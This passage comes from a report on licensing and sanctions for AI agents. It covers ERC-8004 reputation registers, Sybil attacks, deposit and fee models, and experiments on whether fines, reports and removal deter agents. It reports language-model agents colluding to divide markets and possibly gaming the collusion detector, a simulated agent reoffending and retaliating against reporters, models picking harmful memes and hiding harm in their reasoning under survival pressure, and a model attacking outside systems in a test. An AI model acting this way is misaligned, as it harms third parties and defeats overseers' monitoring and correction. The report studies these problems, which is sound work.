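An operator can also change the language model behind an agent's identity. In *ERC-8004*, a discussion on the forum Ethereum Magicians, an AI developer objected that the record doesn't show which model an agent uses, although the agent may behave very differently with a different model. An agent could earn its reputation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one.

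The scores are hard to compare because each customer decides what their number means. Xiong and colleagues found ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars in the same field. An average of such numbers means little, and it is easy to manipulate because the register accepts almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries with an average of 99.9. A single entry of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

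### Half a million entries from few writers

*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each, while 54 addresses on Avalanche registered an average of 33.5 each. Shen and colleagues think the BNB pattern looks like people creating throwaway addresses in the hope of getting the free coins that blockchain projects sometimes give to early users.

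The reputation registers held 505,567 feedback entries by the same date, but only 21,872 addresses had written them, an average of about 23 each. On BNB Chain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 entries, and on Gnosis, a smaller blockchain, one address wrote every entry. Shen and colleagues argue that a register with a few dozen writers offers no more assurance than an empty one. That claim seems too strong, since one competent tester who tried thousands of agents could be more useful than thousands of anonymous customers. But a customer would have to know who the tester was, and the register doesn't record that.

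This concentration isn't itself evidence of Sybil identities, because they spread one party's entries across many addresses and so make feedback look less concentrated than it is. If they are common, the number of independent writers is well below 21,872.

Xiong and colleagues looked for them by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's address and flagging reviewers who shared a first funder. The table shows the result and their other main measurements, which run to 13 May 2026.

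| Measurement | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

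A shared funder doesn't prove that one party controls the addresses, since people who buy their coins from the same exchange might share one too. However, the largest groups also reviewed many agents one after another, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated. The method may flag some honest reviewers, and it may miss Sybil identities if a careful operator funds each address from a different source.

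Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged feedback raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Chain. Some of the flagged feedback may come from attacks on competitors, or from software that gives every agent a middling score.

A separate analysis of Ethereum, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of registered agents had no recorded client by 9 June 2026, and that agents rarely rated each other. Commenters on the post pointed out that most dealings between agents happen outside the blockchain, so some of these agents may have customers who never left feedback.

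Very little money depends on these reputations so far. On Base, where Xiong and colleagues could trace payments to individual agents, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. The registers therefore show that reputations are cheap to fake, but they don't yet show how operators behave when a good reputation is worth thousands of dollars.

An agent's record also doesn't follow it from one blockchain to another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its author's agent, which has a separate identity and score on each of three blockchains, with nothing to prove that they belong together. A dishonest operator could use this gap to leave a bad score behind, as chameleon carriers did with their registration numbers.

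### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people meet at random and deal with each other once, and anyone can take a new name for free. If people treated newcomers as well as established members, everyone who cheated would come back under a new name. The community therefore has to treat newcomers badly enough that a new name is no better than one with a record of cheating.

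Distrusting new agents is unfair to the honest ones, who can't prove they aren't returning cheats. Suppose an agent can gain 100 dollars by cheating a customer. To make it unprofitable to cheat and return under a new name, new agents have to lose at least 100 dollars' worth of business before customers fully trust them. If 1,000 agents join in a month and 990 are honest, the honest ones lose at least 99,000 dollars between them. Friedman and Resnick showed that when participants can take new names for free, no other arrangement does substantially better.

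The computer scientist John Douceur studied a related problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave Sybil identities their name. A computer on a network receives only messages, so it has no direct way to check whether two names belong to the same party. It could require all the names to solve puzzles at the same time, on the theory that one party can't solve many at once. But the puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If that participant is a phone, a data centre with 10,000 times its computing power can pass as 10,000 phones.

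Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because someone with enough Sybil identities can use them to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to issue identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having about the same resources. ERC-8004 has no such authority, and a new address costs almost nothing.

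### When honesty pays

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) ask when the fear of losing its reputation is enough to keep an agent honest. They treat reputation as capital that takes time to build and then brings in income. It consists of the agent's average score and the length of its track record. A higher score brings in more business, and so does a longer record, because customers trust a high score more when there is a lot of evidence behind it.

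In each period the agent can either serve its customers honestly, earn a fee and keep its reputation, or steal part of the money they have entrusted to it. If it steals, it loses its reputation, pays the cost of restarting and begins again with hardly any business.

The condition for honesty is simplest when reputations change very slowly. The agent then stays honest if

f × v / (1 − β) ≥ θ × v − K + N

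where v is the business that customers entrust to it each month, f is the share it earns as a fee, and θ is the share it could steal. K is the cost of restarting and N is today's value of what the new identity would go on to earn. β is the value today of a dollar that arrives next month. The left side is the value of staying honest forever, and the right side is the value of stealing once and starting again.

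Suppose the best agents attract 10,000 dollars of business a month and new ones 100 dollars. An agent earns a fee of 6%, could steal 70%, and values next month's dollar at 90 cents. The percentages come from the paper's simulations, but the dollar amounts are invented. An agent with 8,000 dollars of business earns 480 a month, which is worth 480 / 0.1 = 4,800 dollars in the long run. If it cheats, it gets 5,600 dollars at once and a new identity worth another 54. If restarting costs 500 dollars, cheating nets 5,154 dollars, which is more than the agent would earn by staying honest. If restarting costs 2,000 dollars, cheating nets only 3,654, so the agent stays honest.

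| Monthly business | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating, restart costs $500 | Value of cheating, restart costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,200 | $954 | −$546 |
| $4,000 | $2,400 | $2,354 | $854 |
| $6,000 | $3,600 | $3,754 | $2,254 |
| $8,000 | $4,800 | $5,154 | $3,654 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 | $5,054 |

If restarting were free, cheating would be profitable at every level in this example. Cheating also becomes more attractive when customers give newcomers more business. If new agents got 2,500 dollars of business a month instead of 100, the agent with 8,000 dollars would cheat even at a restart cost of 2,000. As in Friedman and Resnick's result, the distrust that hurts honest newcomers also makes restarting expensive.

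The model assumes that customers always discover the theft, which is reasonable if an agent disappears with their money but less so if it quietly overcharges them. It also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run profit. That may describe an operator fairly well, but it leaves open whether the AI system making the decisions cares about losing a reputation.

### Why a good reputation can be tempting to cash in

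In the table, at a restart cost of 500 dollars, agents stay honest until their business reaches about 4,460 dollars a month, above which they are better off cheating. Each extra dollar of monthly business adds 70 cents to what an agent could steal but only 60 cents to the value of staying honest, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive.

This isn't always so. If the agent valued a dollar earned next month at 95 cents instead of 90, an extra dollar of monthly business would add $1.20 to the value of honesty, and a good reputation would keep it honest. A fee of 8% would have a similar but smaller effect. So reputation works best for patient operators with healthy profit margins and worst for those who plan to quit soon, because they have little future income to lose and don't need to pay for a new identity.

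Penalty points don't create this problem for drivers, because a clean record doesn't make any single offence more profitable. An agent with a good record can gain more from an offence, because customers trust it with more money.

Gatta and colleagues also compare letting an agent keep its identity with a lower score after a theft and forcing it to start again from nothing. In their simulations, a forced restart generally made cheating worthwhile in fewer situations, because the agent lost its whole track record. This is an argument for revocable licences. Under ERC-8004, nobody can remove a dishonest agent, so customers have to notice the bad feedback and stay away.

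### Deposits that a cheating agent loses

A marketplace could require a deposit from each agent and confiscate it if the agent cheats. In the model, the deposit is a fixed share of the agent's business, so it grows with the amount the agent could steal.

Suppose the agent with 8,000 dollars of business has to deposit 20% of it, or 1,600 dollars, and restarting costs 500. Cheating now brings in only about 3,550 dollars. If the deposit could have earned 1% a month elsewhere, the agent gives up 16 dollars a month, which reduces the value of staying honest from 4,800 dollars to 4,640. Staying honest is still clearly better. An honest operator gets the deposit back on leaving the market, so a deposit costs it less than a fee of the same size.

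However, Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never increases the effort an honest agent puts into its service and may reduce it. Good service attracts more business later, but more business requires a larger deposit, so the agent keeps less of the extra income. In the example, the agent's earnings on each dollar of business fall from 6 cents to 5.8, which would hardly affect its effort. If the deposit were half of the monthly business and the money could earn 5% a month elsewhere, its earnings would fall to 3.5 cents, and it would have much less reason to do good work. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

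Deciding when an agent should lose its deposit may be harder. ERC-8004 leaves this to whoever runs the checks. If enough complaints triggered the loss automatically, a competitor could make an honest agent lose its deposit by filing fake complaints, which cost a fraction of a cent each. If a person or company judged each case, the system would need a trusted authority, which open registers were meant to avoid.

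*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) suggests that agents without money could pledge their reputation as security instead. This would probably add little deterrence, because an agent that cheats loses its reputation anyway. The pledge would also be worthless if the agent had bought its good reviews.

### Entry fees and slow starts

An entry fee directly raises the cost of restarting. It also makes Sybil identities expensive. At 2,000 dollars each, a thousand would cost 2 million dollars. Shen and colleagues say that registration fees don't work against addresses that register dozens of agents, but a fee for every agent should work against them too.

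Honest newcomers also have to pay the fee. In the example, a new agent with 100 dollars of business earns 6 dollars a month, which is worth 60 dollars in the long run. No honest operator would pay 2,000 dollars for that unless it expected the business to grow a lot. A high fee could leave the market to large firms, and perhaps to fraudsters who expect to recover it with one theft.

Leaving feedback would also need to cost something, or an operator could pay to register one agent and then give it thousands of fake reviews. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a payment or a completed task with each review, but an operator can pay itself. Shen and colleagues examined a payment system for agents on its busiest day by value, in December 2025, when somebody repeatedly split a payment of 9,997 dollars in half as it passed between addresses. At least 42% of the value recorded that day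 was the same money being passed on. An operator who made such payments would get genuine receipts and lose only the transaction fees.

Xiong and colleagues also propose replacing the average score with the median, which a single extreme rating can't move far. This would stop the attack on the most-rated agent. It would help much less where most reviews are fake, and on Base, 92.6% of the feedback came from flagged reviewers.

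A marketplace could limit how much business newcomers handle, instead of charging them, and raise the limit as their record grows. A new identity then can't steal much, and a cheat who restarts has to spend months working up to larger orders. Honest newcomers face the same delay. An operator can also prepare for a theft by building up many identities at once, which is much easier with software than with human sellers.

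The limit would have to stay in place for established agents too, or they would still have an incentive to cheat. With a restart cost of 500 dollars, a permanent limit of 4,000 dollars a month would keep every agent in the example honest. But customers could then give the best agents only a limited amount of work, and might have to use worse ones for the rest.

Someone who doesn't want to wait could buy an established identity. ERC-8004 makes this easy, because the token is transferable and the feedback goes with it. Unlike the buyer of a fishing vessel with penalty points, this buyer gets a good reputation they didn't earn. Banning token transfers would help only a little, since the seller could hand over the secret key that controls the token.

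### Binding an agent to a person or firm

The most thorough remedy is to check who is behind each agent and link all of that party's agents to one record. Whoever does the checking acts as the trusted issuer that Douceur found necessary. In the model, this makes restarting very hard for anyone who can't obtain a second verified identity. An early design for Estonia's agent code would have made such linking possible for individuals.

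Requiring verified identities also removes much of what makes an open register attractive. Someone has to pay for the checks, people without accepted documents can't take part, and whoever issues the identities can exclude people for bad reasons. If the records are public, anybody can see what a person's agents have been doing.

Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted issuer check each person and give them exactly one name for a particular market, using cryptography so that even the issuer couldn't tell which name belonged to whom. People could then trade anonymously but couldn't replace a name that had earned a bad reputation. They could use unrelated names in different markets, which protects their privacy but also lets a fraudster banned from one market start afresh in another.

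Firms are harder than people to limit to one identity, because their owners can set up new firms. An issuer would have to find out who owns each firm and link the records of firms under common control. Even then, an operator could pay somebody else to register. Government identity registers for agents could do some of this work, but they would have to cover companies as well as individuals. The checks might cost more than the fraud they prevent on small purchases, so a market could let unverified agents handle orders of a few dollars and require a verified owner for larger ones.

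## Experiments on whether sanctions change what AI agents do

A licence deters violations only if whoever makes the decisions cares about losing it. An operator with a business to protect probably does, but the AI system that chooses each action may not. Researchers have begun to test this by penalising language models for breaking rules in simulated markets and towns, with conflicting results. In one experiment, fines nearly eliminated severe collusion between firms. In another, the agent that received almost all the penalties usually offended again within an hour of simulated time.

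### Fines for dividing a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two firms that sold the same two products. Each round, the firms decided how much of each product to make, and the more they made between them, the lower the price. The models had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The firms couldn't communicate, but they could still collude by each specialising in a different product, which would give each firm something close to a monopoly.

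This experiment replicates an earlier study in which each firm could make one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50. With that study's figures, two competing firms would each earn about 1,440 dollars a round, and two firms that divided the market perfectly would each earn 1,800.

The researchers compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. In the first, no rule applied. In the second, the instructions included a ban on collusion and on dividing the market, and a note that regulators might be watching. In the third, a simple program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion and moved offenders up a public ladder of sanctions.

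| Step | Consequence | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, at no cost | Expires after a set time, about six rounds in one example |
| Fine | 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | The firm has to stop dividing the market |
| Suspension | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Expires automatically |

A fined firm earns a credit after two clean rounds and can spend it to lower its fine by one step. It can hold at most three credits, and unused ones lapse after ten rounds. It gets no relief while the market is more concentrated than a split of about 77 to 23 between the firms. A warning expires with time, much as a driver's points do, but a fined firm has to show that its behaviour has changed. One firm's notice in round 25 still listed it as penalised, although it was last fined in round 11.

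| Result | No rule | Written ban | Ladder of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it. The ladder reduced collusion for all three models tested and for all three pairings of different models, but every run still showed at least mild signs of collusion.

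The experiment provides more evidence about fines than about losing a licence, because across the 90 runs the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 possible suspensions because the collusion hadn't lasted long enough.

The firms also had help that a fined company wouldn't normally get. Every round, each firm received a notice with its status and the advice to "Diversify across commodities". No group received this advice without the threat of fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the threat. The program that issued the sanctions checked for the same signs that the researchers used to measure collusion. A firm could therefore escape a fine and score better on the researchers' measure by making a little more of its second product, even if prices hardly changed. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests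 that customers gained something, but the fines themselves may account for some of the fall.

### A town with one persistent offender

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from a simulated town. Its ten agents had different written personalities but all ran on the same Grok model. They could work, talk, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. From the second study on, punching or intimidating another agent brought Influence, a score that raised an agent's wages, and theft brought money. The researchers ran the simulation 79 times across four studies and registered their hypotheses before each study.

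The second study compared four arrangements, with five runs of each. Under two of them, a victim or witness could report a crime, and the offender lost Influence if the report was proven. In one of these, proof depended on witnesses, and the chance of success came from Australian police statistics (30% for a punch, for example). In the other, the system kept a signed record of every action, so a report of a real crime always succeeded. Under the fourth arrangement, the system blocked any attempt to commit a crime.

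| | No enforcement | Sanctions, witnesses | Sanctions, signed record | Crimes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 191 | 267 | 260 | 0 |
| By the agent Anchor | 152 | 249 | 251 | 0 |
| By the other nine agents | 39 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Proven reports | 0 | 17 | 11 | 0 |

Total crime was higher with sanctions than without them, but this doesn't show that the sanctions caused the increase. The number of crimes varied between runs with the same rules, from 2 to 123 with the signed record. The sanctions also had little chance to work, because agents could report a crime only by walking to the police station, which they seldom did.

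In the third study, agents could file a report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. Agents committed 154 crimes with witness evidence and 118 with the signed record. The study had no runs without enforcement, so it can only compare weaker with stronger proof. Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn, so Anchor usually offended again on its next turn.

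Anchor's personality profile contained an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. In its written reasoning, Anchor described being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid, so the sanctions gave it more of what it had been instructed to create.

The penalties may also have been too small. Hyland-Wood and his co-authors calculate that an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 Influence and that a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported and certain proof, the expected loss was about 69, so intimidation still gained the offender 11 on average. Agents would have had to report 38% of crimes, instead of 33%, to remove that gain. With witnesses, the expected loss fell to about 34. An agent that cared only about Influence would have had good reason to continue.

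But this can't fully explain Anchor's behaviour. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in some runs of the second study, crime didn't clearly change. If rewards in Influence didn't drive the crime, penalties in Influence were unlikely to stop it. The other nine agents may have been more responsive. In the third study they committed 28 crimes with witness evidence and 11 with the signed record. These numbers are small, though, and the agents' instructions also told them how certain proof was.

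Offenders attacked agents that had reported them, 32 times in the third study alone. A points system that relies on agents to report each other might therefore have to hide reporters' identities from the accused, which would make false reports harder to challenge.

The study tested one model, and its main test of deterrence used a single agent instructed to cause trouble. The three researchers also have a stake in the result, because two of them designed CoordX, the protocol behind the signed record, and all three designed the rules for refusing crimes. They published their code and data and reported every run, which lessens the worry about selective reporting, but choosing an offender so hard to deter favoured refusal over sanctions.

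### When an agent risks removal

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), language models earned karma, the score that users of a social network give to posts, by choosing memes about real news events. Some memes were harmful, such as those with slurs or false claims about a public figure. The simulated site removed about 30% of harmful posts and deducted karma for them. On average, the best harmful meme was worth about half as much karma as the best funny one. The agents were told that harmful posts might be removed, but not how much karma each kind of meme would earn.

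In a tournament between ten models, agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after the site had removed one of their posts, and 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal. This gap may largely reflect differences between the agents rather than a reaction to removals. Some agents chose harmful memes about 20% of the time and others about 90%, and those that chose them most often also had the most posts removed. Suppose one agent picks a harmful meme in 90% of rounds and another in 20%, and neither reacts to removals. If the site removes 30% of harmful memes, the share of harmful choices would be 77% after a removal and 51% otherwise, which is almost as large a gap as in the tournament.

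Changing the removal rate is a better test. When the researchers raised it from 30% to 50% and told the agents, harmful choices didn't fall. When they lowered it to 20%, four models under pressure to survive chose harmful memes 8 to 17 percentage points more often, while the same models without that pressure hardly changed. These results are some evidence that agents take advantage of weaker enforcement, but no evidence that stronger enforcement deters them.

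A separate set of instructions put the agents under pressure to survive. It raised the karma target, included a rule that an agent that missed it would be removed from the simulation, and added a history of losses and some blame. With these instructions, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. To find out which part mattered, Sakib and his co-authors varied the instructions for three of the models. A higher target, threatening language and an order to maximise karma had no clear effect by themselves. Adding the removal rule in calm language raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%.

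The agents in *MemeEconomy* faced removal for earning too little karma, not for posting harmful memes. A points licence is lost through violations, so the threat of losing it should have the opposite effect and discourage violations. But an agent may face both threats. If an operator tells its sales agent that it will be replaced unless it sells enough, it is in much the same position as those agents, and the licensing authority may not know about the operator's threat. An agent close to losing its licence could also try to hide its violations instead of avoiding them.

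The experiment gives some reason to worry that agents under pressure will hide the harm in what they do. GPT-5.1 mentioned a harm or risk every time it chose a harmful meme under normal conditions, but only 43% of the time under the survival instructions. The models could still recognise the harm. When the researchers showed them 92 of the memes with no karma at stake, they called 81 harmful, but under pressure they had acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same 92. The researchers counted acknowledgments crudely, by searching for words such as "offensive" and "risky". Still, an authority that relied on agents' own explanations to find violations might find fewer of them when agents had the most to lose.

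### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that sanctions work when they interfere with what the agent is trying to achieve. The firms were told to make a profit, which the fines reduced. Anchor was told to create conflict, and losing Influence didn't hinder that. In *Law in Silico*, an experiment mentioned by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, simulated crime fell when agents expected harsher punishment. Each agent made only one decision, so the result shows that a threat can affect an agent that is aware of it while deciding, but not whether agents learn from being punished.

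*MemeEconomy* doesn't fit this explanation well, because removals reduced the karma that the agents were trying to earn. The agents seem to have assumed that harmful memes would earn a lot of karma despite the risk. The firms in the market experiment had a much easier task, because their notices included the size of the fine and instructions for avoiding the next one.

Johnson (2026) points out in *Deliberative Curation* that many agents keep no memory between tasks, so an agent may not know that it was sanctioned in the previous round. Johnson argues that the system must therefore block sanctioned agents rather than rely on them to change. The simulation in the paper didn't test this argument, because no agent in it received a sanction. Forgetting can't explain Anchor's behaviour if the agents could read their sanctions, as Hyland-Wood and his colleagues say.

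Even an agent that knows about a penalty may not change its strategy. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models play a public goods game, in which each player can pay into a pot that benefits everybody or keep the money and still benefit from what others pay in. People usually pay in less and less over ten rounds as they learn how the others behave. The models' payments stayed level or rose, and didn't drop in the last round even when the instructions made clear it was the last. These were fairly small models from an older family, so newer ones may learn better. But the agents in *MemeEconomy* also chose harmful memes about as often in late rounds as in early ones.

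If agents respond mostly to what is in their current instructions, an operator could add the agent's penalty points and the penalty for the next violation to those instructions before every task. This would be inexpensive, and the market experiment did something similar. Nobody seems to have tested the same sanction with and without such a reminder, so it isn't clear how much of that experiment's success came from the notices.

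Results also depend on the model. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose each round between two versions of the public goods game, one of which allowed players to punish or reward each other. Llama-3.3-70B almost always chose that version and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average. The reasoning model o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. This is weak evidence for sanctions, because the Llama agents gave each other only about one punishment for every 17 rewards. They had also chosen their group and were probably inclined to cooperate anyway. Agents running o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting punished almost as often as they rewarded, and earned less on average than if nobody had contributed.

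Penalties might also fail to teach other agents not to cheat, because an agent that sees another caught may learn mainly that cheating is an option. In experiments published in November 2026, Sumer Vaid found that agents picked up cheating from their teammates, and that rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this.

### Should agents care about losing a licence?

Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual penalties for human agents, such as fines and the loss of a licence, are hard to apply to AI agents. Unlike people, AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, so a fine deters an agent only if somebody has built it to take fines into account.

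Kolt warns against solving this by giving agents interests of their own. An agent that cares about its own money has a conflict of interest whenever it acts for somebody else. A shopping agent might choose the shop that pays it the most instead of the one with the cheapest washing machine. An agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down, which would undermine one of the main ways to stop it from doing harm. Such tendencies might also develop without anyone intending them.

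The market experiment suggests a way around part of this problem. The models running the firms had no money of their own, but they responded to fines because the fines reduced the profit they were supposed to make for the firms. An operator could likewise tell a shopping agent that a violation will cost the business 500 euros, without suggesting that the agent has anything to lose. That seems safer than threatening to delete the agent.

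*MemeEconomy* removed the agents' own stake by telling three models to advise a client instead of playing for themselves. The models then acknowledged harm more often, by an average of 12.6 percentage points, but also chose harmful memes 9.1 points more often.

Kolt also points out that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence, not motivation. A customer service agent that gives someone the wrong refund policy may believe the policy is correct. Penalty points can't deter a mistake the agent doesn't know it is making, though they could still alert the operator to a fault.

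### Limiting harm without deterrence

Containment means preventing an agent from doing harm whether or not it cares about the consequences. Suspending the agent and refusing certain actions are both forms of containment. In the simulated town, refusal prevented every crime in all five runs of the second study and blocked 37 attempts, 36 of them by Anchor. Refusal made these attempts harmless but did not improve Anchor's behavior.

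The town's sanctions never included suspension, which might have worked much better than taking away Influence. Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in the third study, so removing it after its first few sanctions could have prevented most of them. Suspending high-risk drivers achieves much less, because most accidents involve other drivers. Suspension is more useful when one agent does most of the harm and its record makes it easy to identify. But the town's agents all ran on the same model, and Anchor's profile set it apart. A new agent with that profile would presumably behave in much the same way, which is a reason to direct some sanctions at the operator who writes the instructions.

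A system can refuse only actions that it can recognise in advance. The town's rules could block a punch, but not a lie or a hostile message. An agent may also switch to something the rules still allow. Some runs in the first study allowed a fixed number of each crime. In one of these runs, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching.

Containment can also make agents less useful. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a security system called CaMeL that restricts what an agent can do with data from untrusted sources. Agents completed 77% of a set of test tasks with it and 84% without any defence. In the town, the rules removed 4 of 39 possible actions, but nobody measured whether this made honest agents less useful.

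Preventing a bad deal may work better than punishing it afterwards. Hyland-Wood and his co-authors mention another simulation, a marketplace of 18 agents, in which an intermediary that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. A shop could get some of this protection by holding a payment until the customer confirms the goods have arrived.

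Whoever runs the controls also has to be honest. In the fourth study of the simulated town, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which did all the checking. When the researchers programmed that organisation to cheat, it let its own agent Anchor commit 71 crimes, dismissed all 42 complaints and upheld 55 false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation checked the others' actions for itself, the same cheating had no effect. This difference follows almost directly from the design, but the agents' reaction to the dishonest checker was less predictable. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, even though none had succeeded, and they never proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents.

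For harms that fixed rules can't recognise, another AI system could review each action before it takes effect. Sakib and his co-authors trained a small model to do this with memes, and report that it made the right decision 97.5% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-5.1. However, they gave their model the category of each meme, which largely determined the right answer. On memes from two outside collections, it was right about 78% and 58% of the time, which is too unreliable for it to be the only safeguard.

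### Retraining the model

Retraining changes the model, so it doesn't depend on an agent remembering penalties or trying to avoid them. It can also reach every agent that runs on the model, just as a software update can reach every car in a robotaxi fleet.

Training can greatly reduce harmful behaviour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a comparison that Anthropic published after one of its Claude models attacked outside systems during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In replays of the incident, the original model began the attack 83% of the time and newer models between 0% and 13%. The newer models probably differ in other ways too, so training aimed at this behaviour may not account for all of the improvement. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also mention a study in which extra training on documents about how a model should behave reduced a measure of harmful behaviour in one open model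 from 54% to 7%.

Retraining is usually up to the developer, who may not know about the violations. An authority that recorded them could pass the details on to the developer, as aviation regulators do with reports of faulty parts. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using the sanctions themselves as a training signal, so that a model learns to maximize its profit after fines. But the model might learn to avoid the fines without avoiding the harm. In their market, for example, it might make just enough of its second product to keep the program from detecting that the firms were still dividing the market.

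## Who should hold the licence, and how violations should be counted

A licence has to belong to the developer, who can retrain the model; the operator, who writes the agent's instructions; the user, who gives it a task; or the agent itself. Penalty points are useful only if the holder can prevent the next violation. The holder must also be findable by the authority, have enough money to pay for the harm, and exist long enough for losing the licence to matter.

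| Possible holder | Still there after the violation? | Able to pay? | Able to change the agent's conduct? | Easy to identify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Often not | No | Only its own next action | Only if it has an ID |
| Model version | Until the developer replaces it | No | No | Only if the operator discloses it |
| Developer | Usually | Usually, except after a disaster | Yes, by retraining | Usually |
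| Operator | Usually, but it can restart under another name | Sometimes | Yes, through instructions, permissions and supervision | If somebody checks who owns it |
| User | Yes | Only for small harms | Partly, through the task | If somebody checks who they are |

### The instance and the model version

Giving points to the instance is the most precise option. If one of an operator's thousand agents starts sending abusive messages, the authority could stop that agent and leave the other 999 running. This might suit an assistant that runs for years and has its own memory, because it could come to behave differently from other agents on the same model. But an instance that exists for one purchase will be gone before anybody can suspend it. The operator can also start an identical copy a second later, so stopping an instance is useful in an emergency but is a weak penalty.

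A record for each model version could reveal faults that no single operator would notice. If 1,000 operators each had two similar violations a year, no operator's record would look unusual, but 2,000 similar violations by one model version would.

A model's identity is easy to change. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a developer that changes the parameters of its sanctioned "Model A" by 1% and releases it as "Model A.1". The paper calls it an open question how much a model has to change before it counts as a new one. If a small change clears the record, developers can easily evade sanctions, but if points carry over to every later version, a developer that has fixed the fault gets no credit for it.

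Suspending a model would also stop every operator that uses it, including those with no violations. It would probably be better to publish the model's known faults, as regulators do with defective car parts, and have someone else hold the licence.

### The developer, the operator and the user

The developer can fix a fault for all its customers at once, and there are few enough developers for an authority to know them all. But the developer doesn't write the operator's instructions, and it may never find out that an operator told its agent to ignore shops' rules. If anybody can download the model, the developer also can't take it back.

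The law on this is unsettled. *Law at the Speed of AI* quotes the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company warns investors of possible claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

The operator chooses the model, sets the agents' permissions and earns money from their work. It can also act quickly by lowering a spending limit or switching the agents off. At least one ruling supports holding the operator responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

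Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions may be unfair to operators whose agents do things nobody programmed them to do. This is a reason to tolerate a few violations, but it is a weaker excuse for an operator that keeps using the same agent after several. A more serious problem is that an operator can close down and reopen under a new name, like the chameleon carriers. Sanctions on the people in charge would help. Idowu and colleagues describe an Australian price-fixing case in which the former heads of two waste companies were banned from managing corporations for five years. Such a ban stops a person from managing a new company, but it doesn't stop their spouse from running one on their behalf.

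The user decides what the agent should do and can't easily get a second legal identity, but most users can't see how an agent carries out a task. A user who asked for a washing machine under 500 euros shouldn't get penalty points if the agent spent 700, but she should if she told it to pay with a stolen card.

The operator therefore seems the best default licence holder. Someone who runs an agent at home is its operator and so could hold its licence, if private agents need one at all.

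### Linking agents to a legal person

An operator's licence works only if the authority can trace each agent to the operator. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that links every agent to at least one identified person or company. An agent could create copies or helpers only if its rules allowed this, and each would get its own entry below the agent that created it. Revoking the first agent's authority would also cancel the credentials of every agent below it. Banks and shops in the scheme would refuse unregistered agents.

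This would suit a points licence, because violations by a thousand short-lived copies would all count against the same company. The register would also help with a legal problem that the purely technical plans leave out. Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound by the agent's deals after withdrawing its authority, if the other party acted in good faith and hadn't heard of the withdrawal. Contracts could provide that an entry in the register serves as notice of the withdrawal.

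The register can't stop somebody from running a downloaded model outside the system, but it can limit whom that agent deals with. The proposal mostly leaves the developer, operator and user to settle in their contracts how they share the cost of a mistake. In November 2026 its authors were still running simulations to estimate how much harm the register would prevent. Their firm has applied for a patent on part of the design, so an independent test would be useful.

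### Operators who cannot pay

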